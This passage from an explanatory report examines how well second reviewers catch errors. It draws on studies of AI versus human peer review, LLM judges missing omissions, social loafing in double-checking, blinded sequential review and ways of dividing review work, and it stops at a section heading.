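An AI system might seem an ideal partner for a human reviewer because it works so differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the official ones the journals published. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each told to raise at most five points per paper. Forty-five scientists then judged whether each of the 2,960 human and AI criticisms was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

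To measure overlap, the researchers had another AI model compare every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper. Two points matched if they were the same criticism of the same part of the paper. The model's judgments had already agreed with human labels on 92.7 percent of a test set.

| Reviewers | Pairs of points that matched |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI system | 5.1% |
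| Two AI systems | 20.9% |

These percentages look low partly because the comparison pairs every point in one review with every point in the other. Two identical nine-point reviews would produce 81 pairs, of which only nine, or 11 percent, would match. Two identical four-point reviews would reach 25 percent. Human reviews averaged about nine points and AI reviews about four, so length explains some of the difference between the human and AI percentages. Even so, the AI systems came much closer to full agreement with one another than the humans did.

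A second human reviewer raised 25.8 percent of the points that one human reviewer had made, and a single AI system raised 27.1 percent. By this measure, an AI system overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI systems' points had no match in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those to be correct.

Two reviewers could raise entirely different points and still both overlook a fatal flaw in the statistics, so a low overlap between their comments does not show that they rarely miss the same problem. Nor does a high overlap show that they often do, since two reviewers who each found every flaw in a paper could write identical reviews. Little overlap between correct comments can even be a sign that both reviewers are missing a lot, and some methods use this idea to estimate undetected errors.

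Kim and colleagues had no complete list of each paper's flaws, so they could not count shared misses directly. Their results allow a partial check, using the human criticisms that the scientists judged correct, highly significant and well evidenced. On average, one AI system raised 36.3 percent of these criticisms and missed 63.7 percent. If the misses of three AI systems were independent, all three would miss about 26 percent of the criticisms. The actual figure was 41 percent. The limit of five points per review must have caused some of the misses, and the check leaves out flaws that no human found. But the result suggests that the AI systems shared weaknesses as well as opinions.

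### A test with 100 known errors

Planting errors lets researchers count misses directly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing the text or deleting something important. Several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, along with two commercial review tools, then reviewed the papers. An AI judge checked whether their comments identified the planted errors, and Litvak checked some of its decisions.

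The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the total to 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought it to 93. The other systems therefore caught many errors that the best one missed. Running the same model three times caught no further errors, although Litvak did not try settings that would have made its answers vary more. An organisation that uses a second copy of the same AI system as its second reviewer may gain very little.

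The pooled result also shows that the systems' misses were far from independent. Based on the scores Litvak lists for 11 systems, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them if their misses had been independent, but 7 in 100 did in the test.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted details of the preregistration (the public plan researchers file before a study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the missing information, though a careful human reviewer might have asked about it.

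Pooling also creates work that the hit rates don't measure. The 11 listed systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including many that must have been duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them all to benefit from the 93 hits. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the other comments were correct. The planted errors may also differ from those in real papers, and the scores will soon be outdated as companies release new models.

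Omissions are hard to catch in medicine too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each system scored two versions of a note, one sound and one with a single error. Across eight designs, the systems gave the faulty version the lower score for 79 to 94 percent of notes with added or altered content, but for only 50 to 63 percent of notes with something missing. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

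Voting did not make the AI systems usable for detecting omissions. Having the system first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method flagged 37 percent of the notes with omissions and about 6 percent of sound notes. It still misses most omissions, but it gives an AI reviewer specific facts to look for, whereas voting only repeats a question the reviewer answers badly.

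People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. If that holds for other kinds of documents, adding a human to an AI reviewer could help more than adding a second AI system, particularly if the human concentrates on what is missing.

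## What happens to checking when each reviewer knows of the other

The formula for shared misses treats each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, so someone who misses 30 percent of errors alone also misses 30 percent as one of two. In practice, reviewers usually know about each other, which can change how hard they look and how readily they object. People who watch a system at the same time often check less when they have a partner. When people check one after the other, the second reviewer mostly keeps up their effort if they can't see the first reviewer's findings, but sometimes checks less if they can see them.

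### Less effort, more effort and deference

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. People in a group clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope, and they can also become less watchful. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on how people use automated aids, cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

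People are most likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates their partner's. A second reading of the expense report repeats the analyst's work, and if it turns up nothing, the manager can't tell whether it was careful or just a glance.

A partner can also make people work harder. The presence of others tends to improve performance on simple or well-practised tasks, an effect called social facilitation, but it can harm performance on complex or unfamiliar ones. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others strengthens whatever response a person is already most likely to make. If so, having a colleague nearby would make a reviewer who habitually compares every figure more thorough, but it would not stop a habitual skimmer from skimming. People may also try to outdo each other when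 everyone can see who found what. Someone who expects a partner to do badly may work harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation.

Deference is a separate problem from loafing. A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval on a document may study a doubtful figure for as long as they would have alone and still decide not to object, especially if the colleague is senior. In signal detection terms, loafing lowers the reviewer's sensitivity, while deference raises the evidence they need before objecting. Both lead to more misses, so researchers have to measure effort as well as misses to identify loafing.

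### How much slackening cancels the gain

Two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of errors, independently of each other, miss 9 percent as a pair. If having a partner makes each of them slacken until they miss a share x, the pair misses x². The second reviewer adds nothing once x² reaches 0.30:

x = √0.30 = 0.548

If each reviewer's hit rate falls from 70 to about 45 percent, a loss of just over a third, the pair does no better than one person working at full effort.

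For any solo miss rate m, the team breaks even with a solo reviewer when each reviewer's miss rate rises to √m. This happens when each reviewer's hit rate falls by a fraction √m / (1 + √m).

| Miss rate of one person working alone | Miss rate of each partner at which a pair gains nothing | Fall in each partner's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 41% |
| 30% | 55% | 35% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

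Good reviewers can slacken less before the pair does no better than one of them working alone, because one alone leaves little for a second to find. Shared misses lower the limit further. The experiment with pairs of friends suggests a correlation of at most 0.31 between two reviewers' misses, assuming that talking produced no new sightings. At that correlation, reviewers who miss 30 percent when working alone break even when each misses 47 percent in a pair, compared with 55 percent if their misses are independent.

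The calculation assumes that both readers become less careful. If the first still misses only 30 percent of errors, adding a second reader who misses 80 percent lowers the pair's miss rate to 24 percent. A careless second reader cancels the gain only if the first also becomes less careful, perhaps because someone else will check afterwards. For example, if the first reader's miss rate rises to 40 percent and the second misses 75 percent, the pair's miss rate returns to 30 percent.

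Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), describe a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person lowers individual reliability by about 15 percent through loafing. In that calculation, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews do worse.

### Two people watching at once

In the experiment Skitka reports, crews and individuals flew the same simulated flights. Participants had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events, but it failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

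Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the other 96 formed 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent, and having a second crew member made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Participants also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, again regardless of crew size. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the published account, likewise reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

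Loafing could explain this result, but the researchers didn't record who was watching what. The co-pilot's multiplication problems competed with the displays for attention. The co-pilot also couldn't respond directly and had to alert the pilot in time for the pilot to press a button.

Another possibility is that both crew members relied on the aid. In a separate experiment with the same software, students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aid acted as a first checker that was usually right, and adding a second human did not solve the problem it created. Two people who read a document after an AI system has checked it could likewise both be less watchful because they rely on that check.

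Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, lists a second aviation study, by Mosier and colleagues (2001), that found teams no better than individuals at catching autopilot failures. This may be the companion NASA experiment that Skitka mentions, which tested pilots only in two-person crews. If so, it is weaker evidence, because its comparison with individuals had to draw on people from outside the experiment.

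Domeinski and colleagues in Berlin found in 2007 that people who believed they had a partner for monitoring a simulated chemical plant verified fewer automated reports than people who worked alone. About every 20 seconds, an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber and its planned action. Participants could verify each report by opening two readings, while also doing mental arithmetic and changing the plant's coolant. The researchers measured effort directly by counting these checks.

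The 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues used 36 participants and 144 reports. Partners sat on either side of a partition, were not allowed to talk, and knew only the pair's result would count. People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. The gap widened during the session, as solo participants checked slightly more over time and those with partners slightly less. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they felt, so asking about motivation would not have revealed the difference in checking.

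Pairs checked an average of 125 reports, counting those checked by at least one member, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by a person working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but the loss may have been only partial. Two people checking independently, each as often as the solo participants, would have covered about 137 reports. On this reading, loafing removed roughly half of the expected gain of 25, and the experiment had so few participants that the remaining gain could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

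The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured only how often people checked. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also counted missed failures. People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. By the break-even formula, a 25 percent loss cancels the gain from independent checkers only if each would miss about 11 percent or less alone. So either the people working alone missed very few failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones.

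The benefit returned in another group, where people expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. They checked and found about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. The feedback can't have taught them anything, because they expected it only at the end. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already tried this with 46 people. Participants with a partner checked less than the others and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, but the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect.

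### One after the other, without seeing the first findings

In both experiments in Cymek, participants searched noisy grey images for the letter E while ignoring Fs, a task designed to imitate reading mammograms. Each image was blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse. Tracking this window showed how much of the image they examined and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E, and a coloured frame warned participants who were taking too long.

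In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's findings. Of the 60 participants, 20 worked alone, 19 believed they were the first inspector in a team and 21 believed they were the second. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek formed the teams afterwards by pairing first and second inspectors and merging their results.

Participants showed no sign of loafing, even though they knew that only the team's result would count. People working alone, first inspectors and second inspectors all examined between 87 and 90 percent of the image area and spent about the same time on each image. Out of nine targets in each quarter of the session, people working alone found an average of 3.6, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1. These differences were not statistically significant.

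Teams found 6.4 of the nine, missing 29 percent compared with 60 percent for solo inspectors. Two solo inspectors whose misses were independent would together have missed about 36 percent. The teams did better because their members happened to find slightly more than the solo inspectors did. At the members' own hit rates, independent misses would have given a team miss rate of 27 percent, so partners' misses overlapped only a little. The overlap is probably greater in document review, since some errors can't be detected without the original.

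Over the whole session, teams found about 11 more targets than a person working alone. They also made more false alarms, 3.0 compared with 1.6, so they gained about eight targets for each extra false alarm. That is a very good trade-off, but in this task an E was fairly easy to recognise once someone had found it.

With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so mild loafing remains possible. However, Cymek describes two other studies with similar results. Cymek and Manzey (2022) used a quality-control task in the simulated chemical plant and found no loafing in either position when the second person couldn't see the first person's ratings. In Bertović's (2016) study of ultrasonic testing of metal parts, people who expected a second inspection detected as many flaws as people who expected none.

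It isn't clear why people loafed when they worked at the same time as a partner but not when they worked in sequence. A heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. The simultaneous experiments gave people other tasks, which made skipping checks more attractive, but Cymek and Manzey's participants also had three tasks to do and still didn't loaf when the first findings were hidden.

### One after the other, with the first findings on the page

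A second reader who receives a marked-up document learns how good the first reader is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied how such knowledge affects people doing a routine error-checking task. According to Cymek's summary, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors than people who checked alone. People who followed a less reliable colleague did not reduce their effort.

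A second reader is partly right to check less after a reliable colleague. If the first reader leaves one error in a hundred pages, the second will usually find nothing, even by reading everything in full. But the second reader is there to catch what the first misses when tired or distracted, and by then may have got used to finding nothing.

Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study reproduced this problem in the chemical plant. When second inspectors could see the ratings of a nearly faultless partner, they made far fewer checks and missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't use the saved time to work harder on their other tasks. First inspectors, whose work their partner could see, kept up their effort. Teams still found more defects than individuals.

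In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 new participants, second inspectors searched the same kind of images as before but saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. A script had placed the marks. They were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, then disappeared in the last quarter, as if the partner had stopped paying attention, leaving nine targets unmarked.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Team |
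|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Image area examined | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. But social loafing means doing less than one would alone, and second inspectors were not significantly faster than people working alone. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors took longer than solo inspectors, though that difference also fell just short of significance. They may have taken longer because they knew someone would see their marks. Second inspectors tended to agree less strongly that they had worked as hard as they would have alone. Cymek suggests that they may have deliberately chosen a quicker way of checking, in which case a manager could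 ask them not to.

In the last quarter of the second experiment, teams missed 33 percent of the targets, compared with 64 percent for people working alone. The team figure is close to the 30 percent missed in the same quarter of the first experiment, and Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better. But the team score in the second experiment combined first inspectors' real findings with those of second inspectors who had seen someone else's marks or, in the last quarter, no marks. In a real team, the second inspector would have seen the four targets that the first had just found, and might have relaxed because of those marks or searched more closely because of the gaps between them.

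The experiment also could not test the main reason for showing a second reviewer the first reviewer's findings, which is that the second can correct them. The scripted marks were never wrong, so second inspectors had no false alarms to remove. They raised few false alarms themselves, which suggests that they needed more evidence before adding a mark. But for three quarters of the session, the script had already marked every target, so they had little reason to add any.

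Reviewers may be influenced more by the work they see from a colleague than by the colleague's reputation. Bertović told some second inspectors that they were following a highly experienced colleague and others only that they were following another person. For both groups, the first inspector's marks covered just 66 percent of the flaws. The two groups found the same number of flaws, which suggests that the gaps they could see influenced them more than what they had been told. A manager's praise for the analyst's accuracy may therefore harm checking less than a long run of documents in which the second reader finds nothing to correct.

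The first checker can be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in the same 320 images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were faultless for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed 5 of the 24 defects.

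Students who had worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed 15 percent, while students who followed the robot found 3.3 and missed 34 percent. Both groups spent about the same time searching and examined almost the whole of each board. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked without taking in what they saw. If so, a firm would not detect this kind of loafing by tracking how long reviewers keep a document open or whether they scroll to the end.

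The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference rests on five defects per person and would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The robot could still be a useful partner. It missed only 5 of 96 defects in the whole session, so a student who left its correct marks in place and found 3.3 of the remaining five would have let fewer than 2 percent through, compared with about 20 percent for students working alone. The loss was in the human's checking, because people caught about two thirds of the robot's misses when they could have caught five sixths.

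The students were told that the robot analysed the boards, but it only moved a camera over them. The researchers left open whether software without a body would have the same effect. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. This behaviour could be social loafing with a machine as the partner, or the reliance on automation that Skitka found in people working alone.

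### Mammograms and medicines

Screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. Some programmes show the second radiologist the first one's conclusion, while others withhold it (blinded reading). Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared the two arrangements in a prospective study of a screening population in the south of the Netherlands. According to Cymek's summary, blinded reading detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms.

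The study involved real patients and trained radiologists, so it is more relevant to professional review than studies of students searching for letters. But it didn't measure how long or how carefully the second radiologists looked. They might have made less effort when they could see the first conclusion, or looked just as hard and deferred to it. The small increase in false alarms suggests that part of the gain came from a greater willingness to object.

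The benefit of a second radiologist varies between studies. Cymek cites some that found a small increase in detected cancers, one that found no increase, and one in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections. None of these studies measured effort, so we can't tell from them whether loafing explains the disappointing results.

Hospitals use double checks to catch errors in the medicines nurses give patients. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a joint or "primed" check, the second nurse already knows the answer and confirms it. A nurse who hears "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" has to disagree with a colleague to report an error. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers mentioned both deference to authority and a weaker sense of personal responsibility.

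Independent checks seem to be rare even where hospitals require double-checking. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) cites research by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) in which staff carried out more than 90 percent of double checks, but only about 1 percent were independent. A hospital could therefore report high compliance while almost never getting the independent checks that the safety argument assumes.

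*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. But most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or measure whether staff did it, so the disappointing results may reflect joint checks more than independent ones.

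Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) mentions studies of community pharmacies in which double checks found errors in 2.6 to 4.2 percent of cases, about half of them potentially significant. These figures include only the errors that the checks found, so they don't give a miss rate. They also don't show how many of those errors a more careful first check would have prevented.

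*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of check directly, though with trains instead of medicines. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

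This result supports separate checking for tasks like comparing an AI-edited report with its original. It doesn't show that two checkers are better than one, since everyone had a partner. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies on that question outside healthcare. They covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, and none found two-person checking better at detecting errors.

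Second reviewers can still help, depending on the conditions. In the 2018 chemical plant experiments, pairs did better than individuals when people expected individual feedback. Cymek and Manzey's teams also found more defects than individuals in both versions of their task, and Cymek's teams did so in both 2024 experiments. Averaging over studies obscures the difference between pairs who have a reason to check properly and pairs who don't.

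### What independence buys and what it costs

Hiding the first reader's findings keeps the second reader from relaxing when the marks look thorough and from accepting a figure because a colleague has already approved it, either of which could lead them to miss an error. The second reader still knows that someone else is checking, but in the experiments on sequential review, that knowledge alone did little harm to checking. Reading independently doesn't help with errors that are hard for both readers to spot.

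The evidence that independent checking reduces misses is consistent but modest. Blinded reading found slightly more cancers, and separate checkers identified misrouted trains more accurately. In Cymek's two experiments, however, the teams' miss rates were almost the same whether or not second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. Hiding the first reader's findings is best supported when the first reader is usually right and the second has other work to do, because second inspectors slackened most then.

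The second reader must then spend time finding errors that the first has already found. False alarms also accumulate, because neither reader can withdraw the other's mistaken objections. How much this matters depends on how common errors are and how much work it takes to check an objection. Radiologists find three to five cancers per 1,000 screenings. Suppose that independent reading raises the share of cancers detected by 5 percentage points and the share of healthy women recalled for further tests by 1 point. Among 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, it would detect two more cancers and recall about 100 more healthy women, or about 50 for each additional cancer. By comparison, the teams searching for letters gained about eight targets per false alarm.

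False alarms do little harm in the expense report, so the firm could give the second reader a clean copy and reveal the analyst's comments only after the second reader has recorded their own. The main drawback would be the extra reading time, and the second reader could still correct the analyst's mistaken objections at the end. The manager could also tell both readers in advance that they will each see which errors they caught and which they missed. This requires a record of each person's findings and a few documents with known errors. In the chemical plant experiments, expecting such feedback was enough to make a second person worth having.

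## How reviewers divide the material

When two people independently read the same document, the second spends much of the time on passages that the first has already checked. A firm can avoid this by dividing the work. It has three basic choices:

- Duplication: everyone checks everything.
- Splitting: each person checks a part, such as half of the pages.
- Specialisation: each person reads everything but looks for a different kind of error.

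When every reviewer reads all the material, fewer errors remain than when they split it, provided they tend to miss different errors and have enough time to finish. Splitting is better if they would otherwise run out of time and all leave the same pages unread, but they can then miss errors that show up only when someone compares one part with another.

### A model of search time

Suppose that a reviewer searches a document in no particular order and at every moment has the same chance of coming across any error not yet found. The chance of missing an error then falls exponentially with the time spent:

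chance of a miss = e^(−t)

Here e is about 2.718, and one unit of time is the time needed to search the whole document and leave 37 percent of the errors unfound. After two units, 14 percent remain unfound, and after three, 5 percent.

If two reviewers each search the whole document for time t, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is e^(−t) × e^(−t), or e^(−2t). If they split the document, each can spend twice as long on every page. Only one person looks at each error, but the chance of missing it is again e^(−2t). In this model, two people looking at a page for a minute each are as likely to catch an error as one person looking for two minutes.

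Blind spots change the result. A reviewer who doesn't know an accounting rule won't notice that an AI system has broken it, however long they look. Suppose that each reviewer has a blind spot for 20 percent of errors, and that one reviewer's blind spots say nothing about the other's. After one unit of time each, the miss rates are:

- Duplication: (0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−1))² = 24 percent
- Splitting: 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−2) = 31 percent

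| Time per reviewer | Misses if both read everything | Misses if each reads half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 47% | 49% |
| 1 unit | 24% | 31% |
| 2 units | 10% | 21% |
| 3 units | 6% | 20% |

Reviewers in a hurry lose little by splitting the material, because most of their misses come from lack of time. With more time, most of the remaining misses come from blind spots, and only a second person can reduce those. For a blind spot of size b and review time t, splitting raises the miss rate by b(1 − b)(1 − e^(−t))² compared with having both people review everything.

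If both reviewers have the same blind spots, duplication also misses 31 percent after one unit of time, because the second reviewer can't find anything the first would never find.

### When nobody can finish

People usually read a document from the front, so two readers who run out of time will both leave the end unread. Suppose each has time to read 20 pages of a 40-page report properly and misses 30 percent of the errors on those pages. If both start on page 1 and their misses are independent, together they miss 9 percent of the errors in the first half and all of the errors in the second, which is about 55 percent of the total if errors are spread evenly. If each reads a different half, they miss 30 percent.

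Splitting the report remains better than having both people start at the front until each can read about 31 of the 40 pages. Readers with time for more than half the report can also start from opposite ends. If each can read 30 pages, both will read the middle 20 and only one will read each of the other 20. They then miss about 20 percent of the errors, compared with 32 percent if both start at the front.

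### Pairs searching a picture together

Psychologists have studied how people divide a search by asking pairs to find a target in a picture. In *Coordinating cognition*, Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008) had pairs look for a letter O among Qs. In one condition, an eye tracker followed each person's gaze, and a ring on the screen showed each person where their partner was looking. Some of the other pairs could only talk, while others could both talk and see the ring.

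Pairs who shared their gaze without talking took about half as long as people searching alone. They were also faster than pairs who could both share their gaze and talk, which the researchers attribute to the effort of coordinating by speech. Pairs typically divided the screen into two sides, and each person mostly stayed on one.

Pairs searched faster than individuals. Wahn and Schmitz (2022), in *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, reviewed 15 articles on joint search and found that accuracy was above 90 percent in most studies, with negligible differences between people searching together and alone. If two people finish in half the time, they use as much working time as one person, so an employer would get the result sooner but with about as many misses and at the same cost in wages.

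Sharing gaze helped more than just having a second person search. Brennan and colleagues also paired people who had searched alone and took the faster time on each trial. These artificial pairs were slower than the pairs who shared their gaze, although the exponential model predicts no difference. This is probably because people try not to recheck items they have already looked at. Someone who checks each item once, in random order, finds the target halfway through on average. If two people do this separately, the first to find the target takes on average a third of the time one person needs to check every item, compared with a quarter if they split the items.

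Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Searching with and against each other* that pairs who share their gaze can halve the search time without making more errors. Their participants searched 25 striped patches for the only upright one, while a red outline showed where their partner was looking. But the researchers also cite an experiment in which such pairs were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as individuals, and two in which shared gaze gave no benefit or slowed people down. In the last two experiments, both people had to find the target before the search could end, so they kept checking on each other's progress.

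According to Wahn and Schmitz, pairs tend to split the screen evenly even when one person is faster. If one reader is twice as fast as the other and equally accurate, splitting the 40-page report evenly takes about 50 percent longer than giving the faster reader 27 pages and the slower one 13. Groups of three searched faster than pairs, but by less than expected, partly because their searches overlapped more.

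### Does searching together reduce misses?

Pairs who search together can miss more than two people working separately. Malcolmson, Reynolds and Smilek (2007), in *Collaboration during visual search*, briefly showed people crowded displays and compared pairs who worked together with the combined responses of two people who worked alone. The pairs who worked together detected fewer targets but raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity was higher and their criterion more conservative. A thesis with the same title reports the same pattern for a more difficult search.

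In *Collaborative Visual Search* (Enright, 2019), the pairs who worked together said they had divided the display into halves. They may have missed some targets that a second person would have noticed. But the pooled pairs also used a more liberal rule, reporting a target whenever either person had seen one. The experiment can't separate the effect of splitting the display from the effect of deciding together. A firm that cares mainly about misses should prefer the pooled pairs, despite their lower sensitivity.

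In *Exploring the Effects of Group Size and Display Configuration on Visual Search*, Forlines, Shen and colleagues (2006) asked 43 people, working alone or in groups of two or four, to search simulated X-rays of baggage for knives and guns. Only one image in ten contained a target. Group members could talk freely, and any one of them could report a target without the others' agreement.

| | Alone | Pairs | Groups of four |
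|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 34.3% | 23.8% | 16.7% |
| Miss rate expected from independent misses | – | 11.8% | 1.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Seconds spent on images without a target | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

Larger groups missed fewer weapons and raised hardly any more false alarms. But they missed far more than they would have if members' misses had been independent. Some images were much harder than others, so people probably missed many of the same weapons. Since groups took about as long per image as individuals, a group of four used more than four times as much working time as one person.

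Forlines and colleagues also combined the answers of four people who had worked alone. This artificial group missed 20 percent of the targets, compared with 16.7 percent for the real groups. But almost all of its disadvantage came from a display that showed each image on four screens at different angles, which individuals found hard to use. With a single upright or flat screen, the artificial group missed about four percentage points fewer targets than the real groups. This is weak evidence because there was only one artificial group, but it suggests that four people may do better by searching separately.

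Enright found a clearer benefit in six experiments, four with simulated baggage X-rays and two with a task resembling the reading of medical images. In all six, pairs were more sensitive than individuals. They did worse than predicted by a model that treats two people's judgments as independent, but better than predicted by a model based on how much individuals' judgments had overlapped. Partners may have looked in different places, which would make them less likely to miss the same targets, or they may have tried harder. Partners in separate rooms did about as well as partners sitting together, so two reviewers may not need to be in the same room to coordinate their search.

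### Looking for different kinds of error

Finding one target can make people less likely to notice another in the same picture. Cain, Biggs and colleagues report in *A Little Bit of History Repeating* that splitting up a search for several targets reduces these misses. This is one argument for having each reviewer look for a single kind of error, since they then have less to keep in mind.

Software engineers have tested a form of specialisation on requirements specifications, documents that describe what a planned program should do. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will later need the document, and produces something that person would need:

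- The tester designs tests for each requirement.
- The designer drafts a high-level design of the program.
- The user writes a manual for it.

Reviewers also answer set questions as they work. For instance, the tester asks whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result.

*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested the method on professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot study and 14 in the main experiment. Everyone first reviewed documents in their usual way. Two days later, they learned one of the three perspectives and used it on different documents. The documents, all with planted errors, described either NASA software or everyday systems such as a cash machine. The developers worked alone, and the researchers then merged the findings of every possible team of three. Each perspective-based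 team had one reader from each perspective.

| Planted errors found by simulated teams | Usual method | Different perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, everyday systems | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| Pilot, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Main experiment, everyday systems | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Main experiment, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Both differences in the main experiment were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and neither difference in the pilot was.

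The largest gain, of 14 percentage points, came mostly from better individual reading. On those documents, the average person found 24.6 percent of the errors with the usual method and 32.1 percent with a perspective. If three people missed errors independently, together they would find 57 percent at the lower rate and 69 percent at the higher one. That difference accounts for about 12 of the 14 points, so the perspectives added little by directing people to different errors. Practice may also have helped, because everyone used the perspectives second.

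In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) directly tested whether the perspectives lead people to different errors. They gave 30 students at Lund University the specifications for the cash machine and a parking garage, with ten students taking each perspective. The perspectives did not differ significantly in how many errors the students found, how quickly they found them or which ones they found. Errors that were easy to find from one perspective tended to be easy to find from the others, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.60. In each document, the students together found 24 errors, ten of them from all three perspectives.

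A study of 30 people could miss a small difference, although simulations by Regnell and colleagues suggested that their study could detect fairly small ones. The students may also have had too little experience to read the document as professional testers or designers would. Even so, a manager who asks one analyst to "read as the client" and another to "read as the auditor" can't assume that they will notice different things.

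In a related method, reviewers look for particular classes of error, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. In a 1995 study at the University of Maryland, students who read this way found more of the errors they were looking for than students using checklists or no set method did, and about as many of the others. A later study of 18 professionals at Lucent Technologies had the same results. Replications with 30 students in Bari and 24 students in Linköping found no benefit.

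Regnell and colleagues summarise nine earlier studies of these two methods. Five of the studies found an improvement. They also cite an analysis by Hayes of why the results varied. One possibility is that participants in the successful studies knew the subject better. Those studies took place in the United States, and one of the test documents described a car's cruise control, which was more common there than in Europe.

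The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers concrete tasks than for assigning them roles and expecting them to notice different errors. For an AI-written report, one reviewer could recalculate every total and another could look up every source, rather than one concentrating on "accuracy" and the other on "credibility".

### Errors that fall between the parts

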